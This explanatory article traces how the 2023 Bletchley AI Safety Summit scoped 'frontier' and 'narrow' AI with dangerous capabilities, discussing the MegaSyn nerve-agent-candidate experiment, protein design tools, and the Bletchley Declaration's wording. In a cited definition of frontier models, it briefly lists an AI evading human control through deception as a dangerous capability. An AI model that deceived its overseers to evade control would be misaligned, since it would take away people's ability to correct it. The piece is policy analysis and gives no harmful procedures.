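# Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the frontier AI policy of 2023, and how it later dropped out of scope

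## What did "frontier", "general-purpose" and "narrow" AI mean in 2023?

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the summit to two categories of AI. The first was "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The second was what it called narrow AI with dangerous capabilities ("hazardous narrow systems", for short), meaning specialised systems, such as AI models for bioengineering, that could do serious harm if misused.

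Rishi Sunak's Conservative government ran the summit through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), under Secretary of State Michelle Donelan. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black organised it as the Prime Minister's Representatives. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* briefing, Donelan opened the formal preparations in early September, while Clifford and Black began talks with other countries and leading AI developers. The hosts limited the event to around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

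Because there were so few seats, the definition of scope largely determined who got one. In a regulatory scheme, the same sort of definition determines whose models outsiders test, which developers must report to a government and who needs a licence.

### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and their relatives

Narrow AI is the older idea. In the summit's glossary, the UK government defined it as AI designed to perform a single task or a small set of tasks, where what the system learns from its task does not automatically carry over to another. The stock example is a chess engine such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but was useless for anything else. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many earlier AI systems were narrow because specialising made progress tractable.

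The most celebrated narrow system of the period was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system whose one task is to predict the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into from the order of the amino acids in its chain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century, and the cell biologist Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, described AlphaFold 2 as the first practical way to predict the structures of the vast majority of proteins from sequence alone. A narrow system can therefore be powerful, and the UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, which officials prepared for the summit, gives AlphaFold as an example of "powerful narrow AI". The officials set it aside only because it cannot do as wide a variety of things as the model behind a chatbot.

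A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, was the obvious example in 2023. The same model could write working code, translate, summarise long documents and do well in many exams, though its reliability varied.

GPT-4 is also a large language model (LLM), and the way LLMs are trained explains its breadth. The UK government described two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer runs millions or billions of text documents through the model, which predicts each next word (strictly, each next "token", often a piece of a word). The predictions start out random, but training adjusts the model after its errors until it predicts the next word much better than people do. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets to make it better at certain tasks or to bring its behaviour into line with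 what users expect. The model learns to translate and to program by predicting words in very diverse text, so no one has to build a separate system for each.

"Foundation model" is close in meaning to "general-purpose model", but not identical. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for any model trained on broad data, usually at large scale, that can be adapted to many downstream tasks. They considered "general-purpose model", which describes what a model can do, but rejected it because it didn't convey that the model is unfinished, a base on which other people build. GPT-4 is both a foundation model and a general-purpose model. A company can also adapt a foundation model into a specialised one, and the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) notes that this can be quicker and simpler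 than starting from nothing.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.) The UK government reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade. It put the reported cost of GPT-4's compute at $50 million, and OpenAI's chief executive had claimed that the model cost more than $100 million in all.

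Regulators value compute as a measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict which abilities the finished model will have. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this argument in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and governments soon wrote compute thresholds into rules.

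The term "biological design tool" comes from biosecurity. Sandbrink (2023) introduced it in June of that year, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, for AI systems that learn from biological data and help users design new proteins or other biological agents. His examples were the specialised protein models RFDiffusion, ProGen2 and Ankh, which he contrasted with LLMs such as GPT-4. He did not expect this distinction to last forever, because he thought that LLMs fine-tuned on biological data could one day become the most powerful design tools. The UK government soon put nearly the same definition in its own glossary. AlphaFold 2 does not fit the definition neatly, since it predicts the shape of a protein that somebody has already specified and does not propose new ones, though it would be useful to someone designing a protein.

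### Between narrow and general

Many systems are harder to classify as narrow or general-purpose than a chess engine or GPT-4. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, plays chess, shogi and Go. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes it as narrow because it learned by playing itself more than five million times, not by generalising. Someone who considered only the number of tasks might have placed it slightly closer to general-purpose.

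A group at Google DeepMind made a grid out of this. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, were trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They argued that any such definition has to keep two things apart: performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard. Some of their placements, from around the time of the summit:

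| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine Stockfish | None yet |
| At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, which makes images from text | None yet |
| At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |

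Morris and colleagues called the placements approximate because there was no standard set of tests, and the right-hand column dates from a period when language models were still unreliable at mathematics. But by their ratings, which judged each system on the range of tasks it was meant for, the strongest systems of 2023 were narrow.

The grid's two columns for generality hide some disagreement, for example over DALL-E, OpenAI's line of image generators. Bommasani and colleagues named the original DALL-E as one of their three opening examples of a foundation model. DALL-E 2 is in the narrow column above, and the UK government listed DALL-E 3 beside AlphaFold as narrow AI. Both classifications may be right, because these models learned from an enormous range of pictures and can draw nearly anything, but they produce only pictures.

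Protein models are a harder case, and they bear directly on the summit's bioengineering example. Researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained a model called ESM-1b on 250 million protein sequences from all kinds of organisms. They used a method from language models, hiding some of the amino acids in each sequence and having the model predict them. *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, a review from October 2023, lists several uses for ESM-1b, including detecting distantly related proteins and predicting local structure and which parts of a chain touch. A related model, ESM-1v, predicts how a mutation will affect a protein's function.

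Biologists therefore use the broad terms for biological models. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* calls ESM-1b "a general-purpose PLM" (protein language model), and *Enhancing efficiency of protein language models with minimal wet-lab data* lists ESM-1v and its successor ESM-2 under the heading "Foundation models". The label "biological foundation models" is now in use too, for example in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). ESM-1b is general compared with AlphaFold 2 but narrow compared with GPT-4, since it cannot write a paragraph of English or play chess.

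Anderljung and colleagues looked for a test that would settle such cases but did not really find one. They proposed two features that separate a foundation model from a narrow one: the breadth of its training data and the range of tasks it can serve. They suggested that ordinary web text counts as broad and weather data does not. A model that only generates music has a much smaller range of uses than an LLM. A dataset of 250 million proteins looks rather like weather data, because it is a great deal of one sort of thing. But Anderljung and colleagues also tied breadth to whether the data covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, and proteins matter to medicine, farming and industry. They conceded that their concepts might be too vague for a regulatory definition, so whether a rule about "foundation models" covers a protein model depends heavily on who drafts it.

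### The two ideas in "frontier"

The UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This is close to the ordinary meaning of a technology's frontier, which is its most advanced part. In practice, the term mostly referred to the LLMs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualifies once its successors are clearly better, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

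Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could also have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

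The British definition of frontier AI has no such clause about danger. The UK government raised danger separately, as the reason for holding a summit, and located the most worrying capabilities both at the frontier and, in some cases, in specific narrow systems. The most capable models are often also potentially dangerous, but a model can have one property without the other. In Annex A, officials wrote that a model's risks derive from its capabilities and how people use it, not from the breadth of tasks at which it matches humans. They were discussing AGI rather than biology, but the same reasoning applies to a model that only designs viruses. It would fail any test of generality, yet it could still be extremely dangerous if it designed them well and somebody had the laboratory skill to act on its designs.

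This works better for some dangers than for others. Deceiving human overseers or tailoring propaganda to a particular reader seems to require a broad understanding of language and people, so one would expect those abilities mainly in general models. But designing a toxic molecule or a pathogen requires depth in a single domain, which is what narrow systems are good at.

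## What had narrow systems been shown to do by autumn 2023?

The best-known evidence that a narrow system could help make weapons came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. It had built MegaSyn, a model that proposes new molecules. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software. Sean Ekins, its chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to find out by trying to misuse their own model.

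### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

MegaSyn normally penalizes molecules that it predicts will be toxic. Urbina and Ekins reversed this and pointed the model towards substances resembling the nerve agent VX. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the model produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. They included VX and other known chemical weapons. Many of the others were new, and the company's scoring method predicted that many of those would be more toxic than VX.

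The experiment was done entirely on a computer. Nobody made or tested the molecules, and the team did not check whether a chemist could make them. Urbina and Ekins were so uncomfortable with the list that they did not narrow it down by further computation. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop, because they had already shown there might be a threat. Their restraint was sensible, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the experiment.

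The strongest part of the result is probably that the model generated known nerve agents that were absent from its training data, which suggests that its scores were tracking something real. This is little evidence about any particular new molecule on the list. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, reaches about the right conclusion: the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model and how many candidates the search then produces, but not that the new structures are toxic.

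The experiment also ran on an old desktop computer, so a government watching for large purchases of computing power would not have noticed it.

The team published a peer-reviewed commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 and briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on its work. It proposed that developers vet users before giving them access to easily misused models, data or code, and that they offer drug-discovery models through an interface that limits what users can request. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, a co-author, hoped the work would be a starting point for policy.

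Other specialists thought the alarm was excessive. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the tools were open to misuse and called the experiment "trivial genius", since everyone in the field already knew that a model built to reduce toxicity could be made to increase it. But he thought the likelihood of an AI-generated chemical agent ever becoming more than a theoretical threat was "very, very low". He reasoned partly from drug development, where models that infer a molecule's effects from its structure give only a partial picture, and many promising candidates have failed in trials or turned out to be too expensive to make in quantity. He also worried that frightening headlines would lead to regulation that hampered research without making anyone safer.

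Lisa Jarvis, in a column in The Japan Times (2022), likewise thought the immediate risk was probably minimal. AI had not yet proved good at inventing new kinds of drugs, so she saw little reason to expect it to invent new kinds of chemical weapons. She cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that anyone who wanted to cause havoc needed a new compound, since existing ones would suffice. I think Lowe's objection is the most damaging, because it applies even if every prediction on the list was correct.

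Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She considered regulation premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many hazardous candidates so quickly could still speed up the process.

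### Protein tools in 2023

Lowe's objection is weaker for biology. Sandbrink began his June 2023 paper with the MegaSyn experiment, then argued that biological agents may be more dangerous than chemical ones because some spread from person to person, so a new pathogen could do harm on a scale that a new nerve agent could not. But he had no comparable biological experiment to cite. He and the British officials could point instead to rapidly improving tools for working with proteins. Scientists had built nearly all of these tools for medicine and basic research.

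Some of these tools predict, and others design. AlphaFold 2, a predictor, helps researchers look for drugs that fit a particular protein. In *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2023) reported using it to find a new small molecule that inhibits the protein CDK20. RFdiffusion, which came out of academic research, proposes new proteins. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, virologists used protein language models to predict how fit a virus would be and how well it would escape immunity, and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Such predictions interest people who worry about misuse because knowing which changes help a virus is valuable both to those fighting it and to those who would use it to cause harm.

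In its discussion paper for the summit, the UK government focused on frontier AI but gave a paragraph to "narrower biological AI design tools", naming AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion. It wrote that such tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions, and that they could support the engineering of biological agents with combinations of desired properties. One of the studies it cited for the second claim was a 2019 paper on the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. That study is evidence that machine learning can help engineer a virus for medicine, but it falls far short of showing that anyone could design a pandemic.

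Sandbrink similarly wrote that existing design tools were limited to proteins with one relatively simple function. He expected later tools to optimise proteins, and perhaps whole organisms, for several functions at once.

Officials were also concerned about how developers release these tools. Companies and universities often publish them openly, and the UK government noted that this makes safeguards hard to apply. Anyone can copy an openly published model, keep it and modify it in private. A company that serves its model through an interface can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but the developer of an open model cannot. The number of tools was also growing quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a later count of 1,107 tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

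The last concern in the paragraph was that language models would make specialised tools easier to use. Someone who cannot operate a protein-design program might be able to describe a goal in English and have a chatbot run the program. Officials wrote that frontier AI could already instruct specialised systems, and that it might one day have similar abilities itself. Their evidence, again from chemistry, was ChemCrow, a language model connected to chemistry tools.

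### More people, or worse harm

Sandbrink's main contribution was to separate two ways in which AI could increase the danger. Language models could give more people access to things that experts can already do. Biological design tools could raise the "ceiling of harm", meaning the worst that a skilled actor is able to cause. He set out the four combinations in a diagram, which he offered as an illustration of what might happen if nobody put safeguards in place:

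| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Without design tools | Most people cannot obtain biological agents, and few actors could cause large-scale harm | More people can do what is already possible |
| With design tools | The worst possible harm increases | The worst possible harm increases, and more people can cause it |

The case for the right-hand column is that a chatbot can combine knowledge from many sources, explain it to a beginner and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about. Later systems might help with experiments that go wrong, or direct laboratory robots.

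Sandbrink gave three reasons for the bottom row. First, some biologists hypothesise that natural pathogens face an evolutionary trade-off between how easily they spread and how severe they are, which a designer might be able to escape. Second, more predictable weapons might appeal to states. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. Third, existing controls rely heavily on lists of known agents and on similarity to them, so they could miss a harmful design that resembled nothing on the list. Sandbrink acknowledged that it was unclear how often an altered design would still work.

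He did not claim that such a catastrophe was likely. Very few people want to cause one, and designing an optimised pathogen would take a great deal of skill, time and money even with AI. The distinction is also less clear than it appears in the table, because design tools would lower the barrier for less skilled people too if their designs became reliable enough to work without laboratory testing.

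Still, the distinction matters for policy, because testing whether a chatbot helps a novice gives a government very little information about what an expert could do with a protein-design model.

### How much the laboratory still mattered

A digital design can do harm only once someone makes it, and much of the skill needed to make it is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Sandbrink divided tacit knowledge into types that AI might affect differently. AI assistants would probably not help much with muscle memory, such as the skill of handling a pipette. They seemed more able to help with small undocumented adjustments to a procedure, or with knowledge spread across several specialists, because they could put these into words. He pointed out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to produce biological weapons even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology.

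The UK government wrote that "significant barriers" remained for novel laboratory work and that current systems had only a limited effect on biological and chemical risks. It expected advances in AI and laboratory automation to reduce some of these barriers.

This objection is stronger against worries about novices than about experts. Someone who works in a well-equipped laboratory has most of the tacit knowledge that a beginner lacks, and might gain a lot from a better design. But there are far fewer experts than novices, and experts would still have to test the design by experiment.

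The direct evidence was poor. In a one-hour classroom exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to identify potential pandemic pathogens and possible routes to obtaining them. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots had added anything. The UK government conceded that studies of frontier AI generally had this weakness. The exercise also covered only language models, and no similar test, even an uncontrolled one, existed for the design tools. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) still found "a distinct lack of empirical data" on the biosecurity risks of AI-enabled biological tools, and noted that most assessments had looked at general chatbots.

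Officials said openly that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. They relied heavily on *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which studied the question for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The officials cited the report before its publication in six of the sixteen footnotes to their section on dual-use science, including those on expert disagreement and laboratory barriers. NTI then released it in London alongside the summit.

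Experts disagreed about the size of the risk and, NTI reported, about which tools posed the most risk. Language models draw on widely available information, so NTI expected them to help most with methods that scientists had already described well, and warned that a novice would struggle to spot their convincing mistakes. These limits are a reason to worry less about chatbots, but they do not establish that design tools are dangerous. Sandbrink called the risks he described "largely speculative" and asked for careful studies of whether they were real.

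### Was there an example outside biology?

The UK government gave only one example of hazardous narrow systems, AI models for bioengineering. The discussion paper treats cyber attack, the obvious second candidate, as a risk of frontier AI, mostly through language models that write code, draft deceptive emails or advise an attacker.

Some of the cyber evidence came from narrower technology. Officials mentioned software that imitates the voice of a trusted contact, which needs no general-purpose model. They also cited DeepLocker, a 2018 demonstration, four years before ChatGPT, of malware that uses a specialised recognition model to stay dormant until it recognises its intended victim. Officials could have presented either as an example of a narrow system with a dangerous use, but they did not.

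The officials' section on dual-use science covers chemical weapons as well as biological ones, but none of its footnotes cites the MegaSyn experiment. This is the more surprising omission, because MegaSyn was a narrow system, and its own developers had directed it towards known weapons and published the result in a leading journal more than a year and a half before the summit.

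## What exactly did the Bletchley summit put in scope?

The British government did not mention narrow AI in the first plan it published for the summit, on 4 September 2023. It announced that the summit would focus on risks that "the most powerful AI systems" created or made significantly worse. Its example was that AI could give more people access to information that undermines biosecurity, which is mostly a worry about chatbots.

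The UK government added narrow AI three weeks after it published the summit's five objectives, in an introduction to the summit first released on 25 September. It wrote that it would choose which AI systems to discuss by the risks they might pose. It thought the most dangerous capabilities lay at the frontier of general-purpose AI and "in some cases specific narrow AI". It did not change the objectives, though. Three of them name frontier AI, and none names narrow AI.

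Officials revised the introduction three times before the summit. According to the UK government's log of updates, they changed the date of an online question session, then added a summary of their preparatory events and a list of attendees, but they logged no change to the scope. However, an earlier PDF, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, differs slightly from the web page of 31 October. In the PDF, officials planned to consider the technology "in certain use cases", while the web page omits "certain". The PDF also describes AI as "products and services", while the web page calls it "software", a term that better fits a free protein-design tool on a university's website.

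The definition of narrow AI varies too. In the PDF, a system is narrow if what it learns from its task does not automatically carry over "to a wide variety of tasks". The web page omits those words, so a system whose learning carries over to even a few neighbouring tasks might not count. ESM-1b, a protein model that biologists use for several kinds of prediction, is narrow by the PDF's definition but might not be by the web page's. In its October discussion paper, the UK government used another test, whether a system "performs well on a single task or narrow set of tasks". These differences look like editorial trimming rather than changes of policy, but nobody could have used the definition to settle a borderline case.

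### Two meanings of "narrow"

The introduction's glossary defines narrow AI as a system designed for one task or a few. In the section on scope, officials also applied the phrase to particular uses of AI. They wrote that the summit would consider frontier AI alongside the risks of the technology "in use cases", and added, "We refer to this sometimes as narrow AI systems." But a general-purpose model can also have a narrow use. If a hospital uses GPT-4 only to summarise patients' notes, the model can still write code or answer questions about viruses. The glossary's entry for frontier AI also notes that it can "enable narrow use cases".

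Each meaning of "narrow AI" calls for different guests and different remedies. If it means specialised systems, the people to invite are those who build them, such as the academics behind RFdiffusion, and the obvious topic is whether anyone should test a protein-design model before its release. If it means particular uses of a general model, the people to invite are the hospitals, banks and police forces that buy access to one, and the natural remedy is a rule about medicine, lending or policing. Under a literal reading of the wording about use cases, even a terrorist's use of GPT-4 would be "narrow AI", and the term would cover almost all misuse.

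Most of the introduction makes more sense if narrow AI means specialised systems. Right after the remark about use cases, officials raised the possibility of people using "narrow AI as tools for general AI", which requires a separate system for the general model to operate. Further down, they said the harms that concerned them lay at the frontier "or in a small number of cases through very specific narrow systems". Their only example, AI models for bioengineering, is also a type of system. The remark about use cases may be careless drafting, though it was still in the text on 31 October.

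Officials then named two categories of risk. Misuse covered biological attacks, cyberattacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. Loss of control covered advanced systems that people would want to align with human values and intentions. A virus-design tool fits under misuse, but it is hard to see how it could fit under loss of control, since it makes no plans and takes no actions of its own. In practice, hazardous narrow systems therefore fell under only one of the two categories.

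The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation out of the summit's scope because it considered that national regulators and existing international bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, could deal with them better. This excluded most of the narrow AI that people encounter in everyday life, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

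### The scope diagram

The government also drew the scope as a diagram with four boxes, two in scope and two out. The UK government's text description of the diagram fits into a grid:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, for example AI models for bioengineering | Low-risk narrow systems |
| General-purpose | Frontier AI, for example cutting-edge LLMs | Foundation models below the frontier |

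The summit covered narrow systems if they were dangerous, however they compared with other AI, and general-purpose models if they were among the most capable, whether or not anyone had shown them to be dangerous.

It makes some sense to treat general-purpose models and narrow systems differently. A general-purpose model's abilities are hard to predict, so its rank among other models was a usable stand-in for its danger. The best chess program in the world is harmless, so judging a narrow system's danger requires looking at what it does rather than at its rank.

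But officials did not explain how to do that. They set no threshold for a dangerous capability and named nobody to decide. Their example is very broad, since bioengineers use AI to design enzymes and to adapt viruses for gene therapy, and most of that work could not hurt anybody. Officials presumably meant only models that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, but they didn't write that.

They never sorted the systems named in their own papers into the four boxes. The rule gives fairly clear answers for some of them and poor ones for others:

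| System | Type | Where the rule seems to put it |
|---|---|---|
| The LLMs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard | General-purpose | In scope, as frontier AI |
| RFdiffusion, which proposes new proteins | Narrow | In scope, as a model for bioengineering |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Narrow | Unclear |
| DeepLocker, malware that hides until it recognises its victim | Narrow | In scope, if this counts as a dangerous capability |
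| DALL·E 3, which makes images | Narrow | Probably out, since other bodies were to handle misinformation |
| AlphaGo, chess programs and software that detects the mood of a text | Narrow | Out, as low-risk |
| Alpaca, a small open language model | General-purpose | Out, as below the frontier |

Alpaca, in the bottom row of the grid, is a difficult case for the rule. Its developers trained it on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and released it openly, and the government pointed out that it lacked GPT-3.5's safety features. Officials also wrote that anyone with an open model could remove its safeguards fairly cheaply. A malicious user might therefore get more help from a weaker model that answers every question than from a stronger one that refuses. The rule can only be right about such models if they are too weak to help much. That was plausible in 2023 but would become less so as the field improved,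 because a foundation model below the frontier in one year could easily be more capable than the frontier model of two years earlier.

The top row also has a gap between "low-risk" and "dangerous capabilities", because many narrow systems do real damage but would be no use to a terrorist. On the first day of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech about such harms at the US embassy in London. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts that she asked whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an old man's healthcare plan is not "existential for him". Such an algorithm is probably a narrow system, but it fits neither of the narrow boxes, because it has no dangerous capabilities and certainly isn't low-risk for its victims.

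The British would have replied that the summit was one meeting among many and that other bodies were already working on those harms. That is a fair defence of the short agenda, but a weaker defence of the diagram, which puts every narrow system outside the scope in a box marked low-risk.

### AlphaFold, left out and then discussed

The UK government published its discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), on 25 October, a week before the summit. In the original PDF, the diagram is directly above the statement that the paper will not cover "powerful narrow AI systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3". A hurried reader could easily conclude that AlphaFold was outside the scope of the summit.

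The summit's scope included two categories of AI, but its background paper covered only frontier AI. Officials attributed the omission of dangerous narrow AI to the paper's "limited focus" and stated at the front that the paper was not government policy. Nobody wrote an equivalent paper on the omitted category. The two annexes were about the future risks of frontier AI and the security risks of generative AI. A minister preparing to discuss hazardous narrow systems would have found little more in these papers than one paragraph on biological design tools.

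Officials excluded AlphaFold because it lacked breadth, which is also odd given the diagram. Under the diagram's rule, a lack of breadth makes AlphaFold narrow, but a narrow model is out of scope only if it is judged low-risk. Officials did not judge AlphaFold to be low-risk, and they even counted AlphaFold 2 among the biological design tools that people could use together with frontier models.

Throughout, they were interested in what a general model could do "together with" a specialised one, as in the introduction's phrase "tools for general AI". They also predicted that narrow and general models would work in teams, and cited HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT assigns parts of a job to specialised models. On this approach, a protein-design tool matters mainly when a chatbot operates it. They gave much less attention to an expert running the same tool alone, which was Sandbrink's main worry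 about design tools.

Officials also went beyond frontier AI in other parts of the paper. They illustrated recent progress with pictures from image generators. To support their argument that people were already handing control to badly aligned systems, they cited recommendation algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. These were existing systems with fairly specialised jobs. Officials used narrow AI as evidence about AI in general, but hardly ever treated a narrow system as a danger by itself.

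### One sentence in the Bletchley Declaration

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China and the United States were among them, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Narrow AI comes up once in the declaration, in the fourth paragraph.

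The sentence places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it describes as highly capable general-purpose models. It then adds, between dashes, "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It ends with the familiar requirement to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day.

The British introduction refers to "potentially dangerous capabilities", while the Declaration refers to "capabilities that cause harm". Harm is broader, because a biased hiring program causes harm, but few people would call it dangerous in the way a nerve agent is. The Declaration also adds the word "relevant", which might be meant to narrow the scope again, but the countries did not explain what a system had to be relevant to. It also omits the introduction's example of bioengineering models.

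In the rest of the paragraph, the countries wrote that they were especially concerned about risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control. They had already dealt with fairness, bias and privacy in the previous paragraph. So "relevant" most likely means relevant to catastrophe, and the clause probably covers much the same systems as the box in the British diagram. But a government could still reasonably read it more broadly.

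The words "match or exceed" are harder to interpret for narrow systems. If the dashes work like brackets, the words apply only to general-purpose models, and a narrow system has no standard of capability to meet. This is the most sensible reading, and it agrees with the diagram.

The grammar also allows the words to apply to everything before them, in which case whether a narrow tool qualifies depends on what it is compared with. If it had to match everything GPT-4 can do, no narrow system would qualify and the clause would be pointless. If a protein-design tool only had to match GPT-4 at designing proteins, it would almost certainly qualify, as would almost every other specialised tool in its own field. If it had to match other protein-design tools, only the best would qualify, and a dangerous tool would drop out of the definition as soon as somebody published a better one, even though a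 person with a copy could do as much harm as before.

There is a further ambiguity, and it has more practical importance. In the introduction, frontier AI and hazardous narrow systems are separate categories. In the Declaration, the narrow clause sits inside the explanation of what the "frontier" is. It is possible to read it as making hazardous narrow systems part of the frontier, and everything the countries went on to promise is about frontier AI:

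- They resolved to cooperate on the risks "most likely found in relation to frontier AI".
- They affirmed that those who develop frontier capabilities have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation.
- They set an agenda for "addressing frontier AI risk", with shared research into the risks and national policies based on them.
- They agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

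None of these passages mentions narrow AI. If "frontier" includes hazardous narrow systems, all four promises cover them, and a university laboratory that releases a sufficiently powerful virus-design tool has the same special responsibility as OpenAI. The countries added that this responsibility applied in particular to systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful", which would describe such a tool well. If "frontier" means only general-purpose models, none of the promises covers narrow systems, even though the countries recognised that they could be dangerous.

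The punctuation supports the wider reading, but nearly everything else supports the narrower one. The British government had defined frontier AI as general-purpose in September and again in October. Neither it nor its guests seem to have told the developers of protein-design tools that they now had special duties. One could make a respectable case from the text that the Declaration covers such tools, but there is little sign that anyone at the summit acted on that reading.

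### What people discussed at Bletchley

The UK government summarised the views of participants at 24 preparatory events, including one at the Royal Society on the risks of AI across scientific disciplines. The summary covers deepfakes, phishing, jobs, bias, open-source models and the cost of regulation, and some participants raised autonomous weapons. It mentions neither narrow AI as a category nor biological design tools. Officials described the summit as "predominantly focused on the risks posed by frontier AI".

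On 1 November, the summit's roughly 150 attendees split into eight roundtables. The closest thing to public minutes is the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), published that evening, which lists key points that officials had discussed with the chair of each session. It does not contain the phrase "narrow AI", and all four sessions on risk had "Frontier AI" in their titles.

Participants discussed biological weapons in the first session, which was on misuse and led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne. They concluded that "GPT4 and equivalents" made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and they expected the danger to grow as the models improved and spread. The record contains nothing about what an expert might do with a specialised design tool, though that fit the summit's own example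 better than novices using chatbots did.

The second session, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, came closest to discussing narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. Participants noted that frontier models would be able to extend their abilities by connecting to other systems, in too many combinations for anyone to foresee all the results. A chatbot that operates a protein-design program would be one such combination. They also noted that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. This applied at least as well to biological design tools, but Michael Frank, in the commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank, thought the scepticism about open models was aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2.

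The other sessions were less relevant to narrow AI, as they dealt with AI in general or with the large developers. Participants in the session led by Josephine Teo of Singapore considered whether people could lose control of future systems, and concluded that current ones were relatively easy to control. Michelle Donelan's group discussed how companies should decide when a model was safe enough to be made more powerful. Another group discussed licensing and the approach to open-source models, and the scientists called for new designs that would be safe from the start.

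The summaries list only a few points per session, so someone may well have brought up protein-design tools without being recorded. The participants also saw demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's research team. Its chair, Hogarth (2023), reported just before the summit that it had 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI, so some people close to the event knew the subject. The record does show, however, that no session chair considered narrow systems one of the main points of a session.

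### What they agreed to do

The most concrete agreement came on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the British chair, describes a plan by ten countries, the European Union, and ten technology companies and laboratories to test "the next generation" of AI models. The governments would develop their own ability to test models before and after release, and would share their methods and, where it was safe, their results. China had signed the Declaration but was not listed among the participants in this plan.

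The statement is about frontier models, and it left out most of the people who would have had to take part in testing narrow models. No university or research institute was on the list. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, whose best-known products were general-purpose models or the computing services to run them. Google DeepMind and Meta were also listed, and both had developed protein models as well.

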